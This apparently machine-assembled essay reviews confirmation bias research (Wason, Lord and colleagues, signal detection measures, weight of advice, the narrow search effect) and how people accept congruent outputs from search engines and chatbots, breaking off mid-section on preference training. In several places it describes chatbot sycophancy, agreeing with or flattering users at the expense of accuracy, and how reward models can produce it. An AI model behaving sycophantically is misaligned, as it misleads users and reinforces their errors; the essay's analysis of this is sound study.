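# Why people accept algorithmic statements that confirm what they already believe

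## What scrutiny is and what can weaken it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since about 1960, at first with number puzzles and later with political arguments. People now get much of their information about the world from search engines, scoring tools and chatbots, so it matters in practice how closely they check a statement that matches what they already thought.

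Someone types "men" into a search box, autocomplete suggests "men suppress their feelings", and the person nods and moves on. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, took this sentence, in Spanish, from Google's autocomplete for an experiment on how people judge statements about gender. Autocomplete draws on factors such as how often people type a query, where the user is and what the user searched for before, so the suggestion is at most a sign that people type this sort of thing and is hardly evidence about men.

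An algorithmic output is anything a computer system presents as an answer, ranking, suggestion, score or picture. Examples include autocomplete suggestions, the order of search results, risk scores and chatbot replies. As a rule of thumb, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes an algorithm as a computer program. A ranking makes no explicit claims, while a chatbot's reply may contain a dozen, but a person can form a belief from either. Acceptance means believing a statement, or acting on advice, after seeing it. A statement is congruent if it agrees with what the person already believed and incongruent if it disagrees.

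Scrutiny is what a person does to find out whether an output is true before relying on it. Here that might mean asking "more than women do?", trying to think of men who talk freely about their feelings, or opening a study that compares the sexes. The person who just nods may well be right about men, but would have nodded even if the sentence had been false.

### Searching for evidence

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review that researchers on AI advice still cite, distinguishes the bias from a lawyer's deliberate effort to build a one-sided case. The bias is mostly unwitting, and it occurs even when people have nothing to gain from the answer.

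In the best-known demonstration, the participants had nothing at stake. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them each time whether the set fitted. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", which is much broader than 2, 4, 6 suggests. A student who guesses "goes up in twos" and tries 8, 10, 12 is told that it fits, and the same happens with every other set that goes up in twos. The student can discover the mistake only by trying a set that breaks the guessed rule but still fits the real one, such as 1, 2, 9.

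Six students announced the right rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while the 22 had tried fewer than four. The ratio of sets that clashed with the student's stated reasons to sets that agreed with them averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the others. Some students struggled to give up a rule even after hearing that it was wrong. One replaced "two is added each time" with three rules that were nearly the same in different words: the middle number is the average, the differences are equal, and the same number is always added.

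Wason thought part of this might have an innocent explanation. Students know number-series puzzles in which only one continuation is right, so they may have assumed that a rule that fitted must be the rule. That could explain the 13 who made a single wrong announcement, but it is a poor explanation for the nine who made two or more, since they had already learned that a rule can fit and still be wrong. Nickerson also recounts Wetherick's 1962 objection that you can't tell from a set of numbers what the person who chose it intended. Someone who tries 3, 5, 7 may want to confirm "goes up in twos" or may want to rule out "even numbers". Wason answered with more data, in which some participants understood falsification and many did not. The objection still has some force, and the safest reading of the task is that people tend to test cases they expect to succeed, and that this misleads them when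 the truth is broader than their guess.

Wason's students had the advantage of an experimenter who told them when they were wrong. Of the 13 who made a single wrong announcement, ten got the rule right on the next try, and the other three announced nothing more. Outside the laboratory, Wason noted, "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". A search engine does not tell users when their inferences are wrong, and a chatbot might even reinforce their mistakes if it is prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is a property of the system that increases the supply of congruent statements, while confirmation bias concerns what the person does with them.

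### Interpreting it

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied an issue people care about, the death penalty. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, they picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which design went with which conclusion. For each study, students first saw a card with only the result, then read the methods and some criticisms. They rated the studies, and the changes in their own views, on scales from −8 to 8.

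Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing. In the figures that Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 1.4 and the other one −1.8, while opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. The reported changes of view are more direct evidence about scrutiny. After reading only the result that the death penalty does not deter, supporters said they had moved 0.7 points against the death penalty. After reading the methods and criticisms of that study, they reported a shift of 0.7 points in favour of it. The result had therefore influenced supporters at first, but this effect disappeared once they had details to criticise.

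The 1979 study is also famous for the stronger claim that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart. By the end, supporters reported being 1.5 points more in favour and opponents 1.7 points more against. This claim has held up much less well. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got the same lopsided ratings and self-reported shifts. But everyone in this procedure reads both studies, so there is no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents alike moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence does cause real polarization, but infrequently. So people usually learn something from unwelcome evidence even though they rate it harshly.

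Supporters might have read both studies with the same care and still graded one more harshly, so harsh grading alone doesn't show unequal scrutiny. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) measured how much work readers did, and theirs is the classic result that comes closest to showing unequal scrutiny. They collected students' opinions and, four to six weeks later, had 54 of those students read 14 very short arguments, one for each side of seven issues, on a computer that recorded reading times. They told the students to judge how well each conclusion followed from its premise and to ignore whether the conclusion was true. Afterwards, the students had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions.

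On five of the seven issues, students rated the argument they disagreed with about half as strong as the one they agreed with, and they spent significantly longer reading it. They also wrote more refutations of its conclusion on all five, and more thoughts about it overall on four, though the difference on one of those four was marginal. None of these differences was significant on the other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood alcohol checks.

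To explain the pattern, Edwards and Smith propose that reading an argument automatically calls up the reader's own beliefs about the issue. If the argument fits them, the reader goes straight to a verdict. If it clashes, the reader deliberately searches memory for material to undermine it, which takes time. The number of thoughts readers had mostly went against a rival explanation, that people simply have more material stored for their own side. That would account for one-sided thoughts, but it predicts the same number of thoughts for both kinds of argument. Long reading times are still a poor sign of good checking, since so much of the extra effort went into refutation. The experiment does explain why readers accept statements that fit their beliefs, which is that they never start searching for problems.

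### Remembering it

The evidence on memory is harder to interpret. Nickerson describes work in which children and young adults remembered their theories and the evidence as agreeing more than they had. Some misremembered the evidence and others misremembered the theory. People also come up with more reasons for their own side than for the other. They may remember supporting reasons more easily, but Nickerson notes that they could equally hold the view because they know more reasons for it. In one study, participants could give reasons for the opposite view when explicitly asked, so they knew those reasons but had not looked for them.

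*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions, drawn from Nickerson's review, that strengthen the bias: a firm commitment to the belief, a wish to reach the conclusion, a source that seems credible, and evidence vague enough to read as support. "Men suppress their feelings" easily meets the last condition because it does not specify which men, how often, or compared with whom.

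### Gender stereotypes as prior beliefs

A stereotype is a widely shared belief about what members of a group are like. Nickerson treats one form of it as a perceived correlation between group membership and behavior, which may be real or illusory. Either way, a stereotype is a prior belief, and it can shape how people look for evidence, as "goes up in twos" did for Wason's students.

People can hold such a belief without noticing because it works mostly as an expectation. In an experiment by Darley and Gross that Nickerson reports, two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Those who believed that the child came from a wealthier background rated her abilities above her grade level, and those who believed she came from a poorer one rated them below. The viewers drew on a belief about class and then saw the tape as confirming it. Beliefs about gender are probably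 even easier to confirm this way, since people meet men and women every day and can readily find an example.

Examples are weak evidence, though. The strength of evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, P(D|H) / P(D|not H), which is the probability of an observation D if the hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. Suppose the user with the search box remembers three men who never talk about their feelings. Such memories are likely if men are more reserved than women, but they are also likely if the sexes do not differ, because most people know a few reserved men and a few reserved women. The ratio is then close to 1, so the memories should barely change anyone's mind. Nickerson's review describes a common tendency to consider only the numerator, P(D|H). To the user, it feels like recognising something familiar, and they may never ask whether the memories are good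 evidence.

### Four explanations of the same nod

Confirmation bias is only one reason why someone might accept an algorithmic output unchecked, and people often run the reasons together.

Automation bias is following a machine's output because a machine produced it, either despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. Some authors use the term for any tendency to believe computers. *Computer Says No* (2021) uses it more narrowly, for cases where the advice is wrong and the person neither questions it nor seeks more information. The reason for the deference matters most here. If people defer because the advice came from a machine, they should defer less to the same advice from a colleague.

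Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes it as the opposite error to automation bias, which is complying with such advice too much. According to *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people grow more averse after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans overall.

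Selective adherence is a form of confirmation bias in which people follow advice more often when it matches a stereotype or an earlier judgement.

Scrutiny can also weaken because people don't make the effort. Beck and colleagues start from the principle that people minimise mental work and may accept a suggestion for that reason alone. People may also be unable to scrutinise a suggestion properly. Officials sometimes rubber-stamp a computer's proposal because they lack the time, context or skills to assess the individual case.

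| Explanation | Congruent output: the person… | Incongruent output: the person… | The pattern depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | accepts it unchecked | accepts it too, even against other evidence | whether a machine is the source |
| Algorithm aversion | gives it little weight | rejects it, even where the machine is more accurate | whether a machine is the source, and its past errors |
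| Confirmation bias, selective adherence | accepts it with little scrutiny | examines it closely and often rejects it | fit with the prior belief |
| Lack of effort | accepts it unchecked | does not check it either, and takes the easiest course | how much work checking takes |

Three of the four rows predict the same behaviour for congruent outputs, so watching people accept statements they agree with cannot show why they accept them, much as 8, 10, 12 could not expose a wrong rule. An experimenter has to add incongruent outputs, and ideally also attribute the same statement to a human and vary how hard it is to check. The explanations can also overlap. A tired caseworker who sees a score that matches a first impression may fit three rows at once.

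Whether a person accepts a statement depends on both sensitivity, which is how well they tell true statements from false ones, and their acceptance threshold, which is how convincing a statement must seem before they accept it. Suppose someone reads 20 true and 20 false statements and accepts 16 of the true ones and 4 of the false ones. With a lower threshold, the same person might accept 19 true and 10 false. A standard measure of sensitivity, the difference between the two acceptance rates after conversion to z-scores, hardly changes (1.7 against 1.6), but the person now believes more than twice as many falsehoods. Agreement with a prior belief could likewise lower the threshold for a statement without reducing the person's ability to tell true from false.

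### Skills and literacy

Digital skills are the ability to find, judge and use information with digital tools. Algorithm literacy is narrower. It means knowing where algorithms are at work, how they produce outputs, and how to evaluate those outputs. AI literacy is the same knowledge applied to AI systems such as chatbots. A user with good digital skills could find a study on men and emotional expression. An algorithm-literate user would know that the suggestion in the search box partly reflects other people's queries. An AI-literate user would know that a chatbot can write a fluent sentence with no source behind it. These are all capacities, and Wason already distinguished the capacity to reason scientifically, which teachers can train, from the readiness to do so when a problem does not look like science.

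*Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) reviewed 169 publications and divided algorithm literacy into what people know, what they feel and what they do. It found four things users do in response to algorithms: shape the feed to fit their own goals, comply with it, game it, and limit its influence. Checking whether a particular output is true is not among them, perhaps because so much of this research concerns social media feeds. Users' knowledge is also hard to measure, because companies keep their algorithms secret and researchers often have no correct answers to score users against. Of the 117 publications that dealt with knowledge, 15 used a factual benchmark. The other 102 studied how users think about algorithms, and a user's theory of how a feed works can be detailed but wrong.

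## Telling biased acceptance from reasonable trust

A pharmacist might test a new chatbot by asking about drugs she knows well. If the answers match what she already believes, she will reasonably trust it more on drugs she knows less about. So people who trust a source more when it agrees with them are not necessarily biased. Whether they are depends on how well founded their own beliefs are and on how the source arrived at its answer.

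### Why agreement can justify trust

Bayes' rule gives the right amount of extra trust. For a hypothesis H and an observation D, it is:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / [P(D|H) × P(H) + P(D|not H) × P(not H)]

Here H is "this source is good" and D is what the source answers. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and asks a source about it. The source is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or worthless, meaning right 50% of the time. A good source will agree with the user if the claim is true and the source gets it right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if the claim is false and the source gets it wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). That adds up to 0.74. A worthless source will agree half the time. The probability that the source is good then becomes:

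- if it agrees, 0.74 × 0.5 / (0.74 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.60
- if it disagrees, 0.26 × 0.5 / (0.26 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34

The user starts at 50% and ends up with quite different levels of trust after a single answer, without wanting the claim to be true.

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) makes this kind of argument about scientists, who rate a study more highly when its result fits what they already think. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) applies it to news. In its model, readers who are unsure how good an outlet is infer higher quality when its reports match their expectations, so outlets slant their reports towards what readers believe. This can leave everyone worse off even though the readers reason correctly. The model predicts less slant where readers also get independent evidence about what is true.

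The same numbers also determine how confident the user should be in the claim. Averaged over the two possibilities, the source is right 70% of the time, so the user's confidence should rise from 80% to about 90% if the source agrees and fall to about 63% if it disagrees. On these assumptions, Bayes' rule allows a user to trust a source less because it disagrees, but the user must also become less sure of the claim rather than stay at 80%.

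### Where the argument fails

The calculation takes the user's 80% confidence as given. If the user has no real grounds for the belief and should be only 50% sure, a good source is as likely to agree as a worthless one, so agreement is no evidence of the source's quality. This might be true of someone who is 80% sure that men suppress their feelings only because everyone seems to think so. If another user is 80% sure of the opposite, the same answer will raise one user's trust to 60% and lower the other's to 34%, even though both have applied the rule correctly.

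These differences can grow with repeated use. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2023) models people who learn which sources to trust by comparing reports with their own reasoning, which they know is noisy but assume is unbiased. Suppose someone's reasoning correlates 0.2 with the truth and 0.1 with their party's line. A perfectly accurate source would correlate 0.2 with this person's reasoning, and a source that only repeats the party line would correlate 0.1. Because 0.1 is half of 0.2, the person credits the party-line source with an accuracy of 0.5, when its true accuracy is zero. They rate a source that repeats the other party's line at −0.5, as if it tended to report the opposite of the truth. The effect is strongest on subjects people know little about, because even a slight bias is then large relative to what they know. People in the model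 may also become overconfident in their own reasoning, and seeing a wide range of sources doesn't necessarily help. These results are theoretical, so they show how much small biases could distort trust but don't measure how much they do in practice.

People can also count the same belief twice. Suppose the source disagrees with a user who is 80% confident in a claim. The user first lowers the probability that the source is good to 34%, then uses that lower figure to decide how far to change their mind about the claim. Their confidence in the claim falls to about 70%, when it should fall to 63%, because they have used their initial 80% both to lower their trust in the source and to judge the claim. It is fine to carry the lower trust over to the next question, as the pharmacist does, but not to apply it to the answer that lowered it. Double counting could partly explain why the students in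 Lord and colleagues' experiment gave so little credit to the death penalty study they disagreed with, though ratings alone can't establish that.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the source reached its answer independently of the user. An autocomplete suggestion adds very little evidence for a stereotype if the people whose queries shaped it hold the stereotype for the same reasons as the user. A chatbot may even be sycophantic and take its answer from the user's prompt. Suppose the worthless source in the example always agrees with the user instead of guessing. Agreement then lowers the probability that the source is good from 50% to about 43%, since 0.74 × 0.5 / (0.74 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.43. So whether agreement should raise or lower trust depends on what a bad source would have answered.

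### Sensitivity and acceptance threshold

Researchers usually can't tell how well founded a participant's beliefs are, so they look for patterns in what people accept. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, use two measures from signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no judgements. Both are calculated from H, the share of true statements that a person accepts, and F, the share of false statements that the person accepts. The function z converts each share into a standard normal score, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

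Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Acceptance threshold: c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

Take someone with the following record:

| Statements | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Incongruent | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | 0.50 |

This person tells true from false equally well in both rows but needs less convincing when a statement is congruent. Simpler scores can hide this difference. The share of correct verdicts, for example, is 67% in both rows. Researchers would find the person more accurate on congruent statements if they used only true statements, and less accurate if they used only false ones.

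Real data can show a similar pattern. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, a study of news headlines, found no credible effect of political congruence on sensitivity (how well people tell true from false), but a clear effect on the threshold for accepting a headline as true. Gawronski and colleagues found a strong threshold shift across four experiments with 2,423 people, and its size was unrelated to overall sensitivity. The shift was also a better predictor than sensitivity of who would fall for misinformation. They showed statements without sources to avoid a common flaw in fake-news research. If false headlines carry the name of a dubious outlet and true ones the name of a mainstream outlet, people can do well just by knowing the outlets.

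A person can be hard to convince in general and still be biased. In one of the two studies in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, participants accepted only 46% of true statements and 28% of false ones, so they rejected too much. Yet they scored well above zero on myside bias, the tendency to accept statements more readily when they fit one's views. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, therefore treat the overall threshold for accepting statements and myside bias as separate factors.

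A shifted threshold can be reasonable. If wrongly accepting a statement is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the best threshold is c = ln[P(false)/P(true)] / d′, which is lower for kinds of statements that are usually true. The thresholds in the table are right for someone who expects about 62% of congruent statements and 38% of incongruent ones to be true. That can be a reasonable expectation for a person whose beliefs are mostly sound. If half the statements of each kind are true, the shift lowers this person's accuracy from about 69% to 67%, but a participant may have no way of knowing the proportion.

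Researchers can apply the same measures to advice, where a hit is taking correct advice and a false alarm is taking wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for how often a person with an AI adviser ends up right. Suppose that on two-option questions the person alone is right 62% of the time, the AI is right 76% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The formula then gives an accuracy of 76% for a person who always takes the advice and 62% for one who never does. So people who can't tell good advice from bad will be right most often if they accept all of it, as long as the adviser is more accurate than they are.

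In this formula, though, advice matters only when the person and the AI disagree. With the same figures, both will be wrong, and so agree, on about 9% of questions. The formula counts these as errors, although they are the cases where checking an AI answer that matches the person's own could help most.

### Weight of advice

Research on numerical advice has much the same gap. The usual measure is:

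weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is the distance they move toward it, divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. Someone who first says 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the advice is 40, the divisor is zero and the weight is undefined whatever the person does next, so the measure cannot capture how people respond to advice that confirms their estimate. It is also too sensitive to small changes when the advice is close to the first estimate. After advice of 41, a person who moves to 41 scores 1 and a person who stays at 40 scores 0.

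Researchers may exclude cases in which advice confirms what people already believe. In an experiment on forecasts, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excluded rounds in which the advice was within five units of the participant's first forecast, and so more or less confirmed it. In the remaining rounds, the average weight participants gave the advice was 0.38 and 0.41 for two kinds of AI adviser and 0.44 for a human expert. This comparison gives no sign that people defer more to machines than to humans, but because of the exclusion, it is not evidence either way about how people treat advice that confirms their view.

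Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, studied how people respond to advice close to their first estimate. They had 27 students estimate distances between European capitals and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. The students then saw an estimate, supposedly from someone who had done well in an earlier experiment, and gave a final estimate and a new confidence rating. A computer had actually produced the advice by shifting each student's own estimate up or down by 5% to 75%.

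When the advice was closest to their own estimate, students kept that estimate about 80% of the time, which counts as giving the advice zero weight. But their confidence also rose most in these cases. The gain disappeared once the advice differed from their estimate by about 35–40%. A second experiment, on the calories in food, showed the same pattern. So advice can make people more confident even when it appears to have no weight.

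The students' confidence was unjustified because their "adviser" was an altered copy of their own guess, but they couldn't have known this. With a real independent adviser, some extra confidence would have been right, just as the user in the earlier example should go from 80% to 90%.

### Confidence, reading time and source-checking

Researchers therefore also need to measure confidence and compare it with accuracy. A rise from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale doesn't show whether someone has become too confident. Probabilities are better because researchers can count how many of the claims that people call 90% likely are true.

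Reading time measures effort but not its purpose. In Edwards and Smith's experiment, people were often trying to refute what they read. Source-checking, such as opening a link, is a closer measure of scrutiny, but it misses the checks that people do in their heads. Checking some answers less than others can also be reasonable, because a user with good grounds for trusting an answer has less need to check it.

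### Beliefs before and after an AI recommendation

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, avoided the problem with weight of advice by asking for probabilities before and after the advice. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information, here the AI.) They showed 377 US adults 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21 when photographed. An "AI Assistant" then gave its prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. More accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning a $6 bonus. Half of the participants were told how accurate the AI was.

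The AI answered "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not. A participant who is 70% sure that someone is over 21 and then sees "Over 21" should therefore move to 0.7 × 0.825 / (0.7 × 0.825 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 87%. The table compares this calculation with the averages that Kovach and colleagues found. For the starting beliefs of 45% and 55%, it uses the midpoint of their range.

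| Belief that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average belief afterwards | Belief by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 (disagrees) | 32% | 7% |
| about 45% | Over 21 (disagrees) | about 53% | 69% |
| 70% | Over 21 (agrees) | about 70% | 87% |
| about 55% | Under 21 (disagrees) | about 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 (disagrees) | 78% | 91% |

Advice that agreed with participants' views had almost no effect. On average, an "Over 21" recommendation did not move participants whose estimates were already above 62%, and an "Under 21" recommendation did not move those already below 31%. Advice that contradicted their views moved participants too little when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain.

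A simple rule, weighted Inertial Updating, describes the averages fairly well. Under this rule, a person whose belief is already on the AI's side of 50% doesn't change it, and anyone else moves 56% of the way to 50%. The rule captured 91% of the variation that any rule could have predicted, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule.

Participants did not dismiss advice that contradicted them, and agreement did not make them noticeably more certain, contrary to what the common account of confirmation bias predicts. The second result is also hard to reconcile with the confidence gains that Schultze and colleagues found. The wording of the advice may be one reason. A participant at 70% already thinks that the person is "more likely over 21", so the recommendation may not seem to add anything, whereas a second numerical estimate close to one's own is a more striking coincidence.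 Leaving an answer unchanged also takes the least effort, and participants did so in 78.6% of cases.

The Bayesian column is open to dispute because it assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's. Both were judging the same photograph, and a 19-year-old who looks 25 may fool both. They agreed in 62.5% of cases, whereas unrelated errors would have produced agreement in about 56%. Agreement was therefore weaker evidence than the table implies, and a small response to it was partly justified. Kovach and colleagues point out that if the AI's accuracy can vary with what the participant sees in each photograph, Bayes' rule is compatible with almost any revision. The exception is a person at exactly 0% or 100%, who should never move. Participants who started at or near those extremes often moved a long way.

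Participants spent about four seconds on their first answer and were right 61.8% of the time, yet they most often reported confidence between 96% and 100%. Many were probably much too sure, so a person who drops from 98% to 78% after the AI disagrees may be sensibly correcting a careless first answer. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't account for this because the rule takes the starting belief as given, as with the user's 80%.

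Overall, participants still used the AI too little. Their final answers were right 66.2% of the time, while the AI's recommendations were right 76.3% of the time. Information about the AI's accuracy did not noticeably change how they revised their beliefs. Participants also varied a lot. About 8% never changed an answer, and the flexible version of Bayes' rule better described roughly a third of participants.

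The experiment is good evidence about how people combine a quick impression with brief advice, but much weaker evidence about stereotypes or politics, because people care little about the age of a stranger in a photograph.

### What a study needs in order to show bias

A study that is meant to show biased acceptance of algorithmic output, rather than reasonable trust, should meet four conditions:

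1. The researchers measure each person's belief before the output appears. Otherwise they have to guess which statements are congruent from the person's sex or party. It helps to leave a gap of some weeks, as Edwards and Smith did, so that participants are not just defending an answer they have recently given.
2. The researchers know which statements are true, and they include both true and false ones. Without this they can't separate sensitivity from the acceptance threshold, or tell whether extra confidence was deserved.
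3. Congruent and incongruent items match in difficulty, wording and the share that are true. The neatest way to do this is to give the same items to people with opposite beliefs. Participants should also know the share that are true, because then they can't justify a lower threshold for congruent items by expecting more of them to be true.
4. Some participants receive the same output from a human source, so that the researchers can check for automation bias.

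Kovach and colleagues measured prior beliefs and knew the truth, but their study had no human adviser. They also re-examined data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who gave people identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People revised their answers similarly under both labels. Experiments with Dutch teachers also include a human comparison. Using identical advice is limited because a typical human adviser would not give exactly the AI's answers, and people may respond differently to advice that a human would really give.

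## Asking a question without building in the answer

In ordinary use, people influence an algorithm's output, whereas in an experiment on trust the researcher decides it. People's beliefs affect how they word a search, and the search engine returns pages that match the wording. Autocomplete can suggest a slanted wording before the user has finished typing, and a chatbot can adjust its reply to an opinion in the prompt. In each case, the output's agreement with the user is not independent evidence that the user is right.

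### The wording of a search

In the weeks after the US presidential election of November 2020, people in more Republican states were more likely to search Google for "Trump win" or "Trump won" than for "Biden win" or "Biden won" (the correlation with Republican vote share across states was 0.53). *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) opens with this example. The narrow search effect occurs when people put their beliefs into their search terms, get results that fit those terms, and so change their minds less than they would after a broader search. Leung and Urminsky tested it in 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

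In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Most terms were neutral. The share that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The correlation between belief and wording was weak, at 0.13 to 0.24. It was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 other people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding them hardly changed the correlation (0.31). So the slant seems mostly unintentional, as it was for Wason's students.

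Leung and Urminsky measured how slanted search results affect beliefs by randomly assigning 1,658 people to google one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards leaned towards the phrase they had searched for. The gap between the two groups ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. On a seven-point scale of how healthy caffeine is, people averaged 5.06 after searching for its benefits, 3.51 after searching for its risks and 4.43 after searching for both. The phrase alone probably did not cause the gap, because beliefs did not differ among another 251 people who saw identical results under different phrases. The effect can extend to behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink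 over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

These experiments, though, used completely one-sided searches, which most people don't write. In a more realistic study of 751 people, half used their own search terms and the rest were told to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own terms, each extra point of belief before the search went with an extra 0.64 of a point after it, compared with 0.55 in the other group. The wording of the search accounted for only 0.045 of that 0.64. The narrow search effect is real, but on this evidence it explains only a small part of why people keep their beliefs after a search.

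Leung and Urminsky also tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second search in the user's own words | 130 | Final beliefs were no less tied to the original ones |
| Asking people before the search how the opposite term might have changed their beliefs | 431 | The gap between people who searched for benefits and for risks fell from 1.67 to 0.87 points |
| Mixing balanced results into the user's own results (caffeine) | 193 | Average belief of 4.72 instead of 4.22 |
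| Showing only balanced results (age and thinking ability) | 770 | Average belief of 3.88 instead of 3.28 |
| Instructing a chatbot to give a balanced answer (age and thinking ability) | 793 | Average belief of 3.98 instead of 3.40 |

Participants found the broader results about as useful and relevant as the narrow ones, and Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm works better than relying on users to correct themselves. The last three rows show that different results lead to different beliefs, but not that the new beliefs were more accurate or that people's earlier opinions mattered less. The study with 751 people is better evidence on whether earlier opinions mattered less. Balance can also be the wrong aim when one side is false, and Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results could expose some users to more misinformation. They expect less benefit on topics where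 people resist changing their minds.

### Suggestions from autocomplete

Each factor that Serrano and colleagues list as shaping Google's autocomplete suggestions can introduce beliefs from a different source. Frequent queries reflect what other people think or wonder about, the user's location adds what people nearby search for, and search history can return users' own earlier assumptions to them. If suggestions follow local searches closely, people in Republican and Democratic states could have seen different suggestions about who won the 2020 election.

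People also search for claims they doubt, so a common query may not reflect a common belief. And if the system counts an accepted suggestion as a new query, a slightly more popular phrase will be suggested more often, and more people will then choose it.

Even a person with no opinion can run a slanted search by accepting a suggestion. Leung and Urminsky's random assignment is a reasonable stand-in for this, because their participants also searched with words that someone else had chosen. Their beliefs followed the results. The experiment did not address how often people accept slanted suggestions in practice.

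### Searching by chatbot

People write to chatbots in whole sentences, which leaves more room for an opinion. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay about it. Participants used a web search, a chatbot, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

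The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries that leaned towards their own view and subtracted the percentage that leaned against it. The difference averaged 1.5 points with web search, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. People made only three or four queries each, so 15 points is about half a query per person. Afterwards, everyone read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, web searchers agreed with the article on their own side 0.80 points more than with the opposing one. For the two chatbot groups, the gaps were 1.79 and 1.89 points. People's reported attitudes barely moved in any group, and their essays were equally one-sided in all three. In a second experiment, with 213 people, queries were even more slanted when the chatbot's answers favored the user's opinion.

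The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so these results may not carry over to current systems or to people who now use them daily. Newer studies have looked at narrower questions. In an experiment with live-event listings, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) found that people who used chat searched fewer of the three categories on offer (music, sports, and arts and theatre), but this is weak evidence about beliefs. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) ran 11,000 real queries through five search systems and found that different systems can give different sources and framing for the same query, but it did not study users.

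Leung and Urminsky also showed 774 people replies from ChatGPT 3.5 to slanted queries. The replies mentioned the other side, but people's beliefs still followed the slant of the query, with gaps of about 0.5 standard deviations for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. The gap was much smaller than with Google results for nuclear energy, larger for crime and about the same for gas prices. Some systems rewrite slanted queries. Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing, for example, turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did this inconsistently, and the narrow search effect still appeared when people used it to ask about caffeine.

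### How training can produce sycophancy

A chatbot can also agree with users because its training rewarded agreement. In a common method, developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score r, and then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is:

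P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

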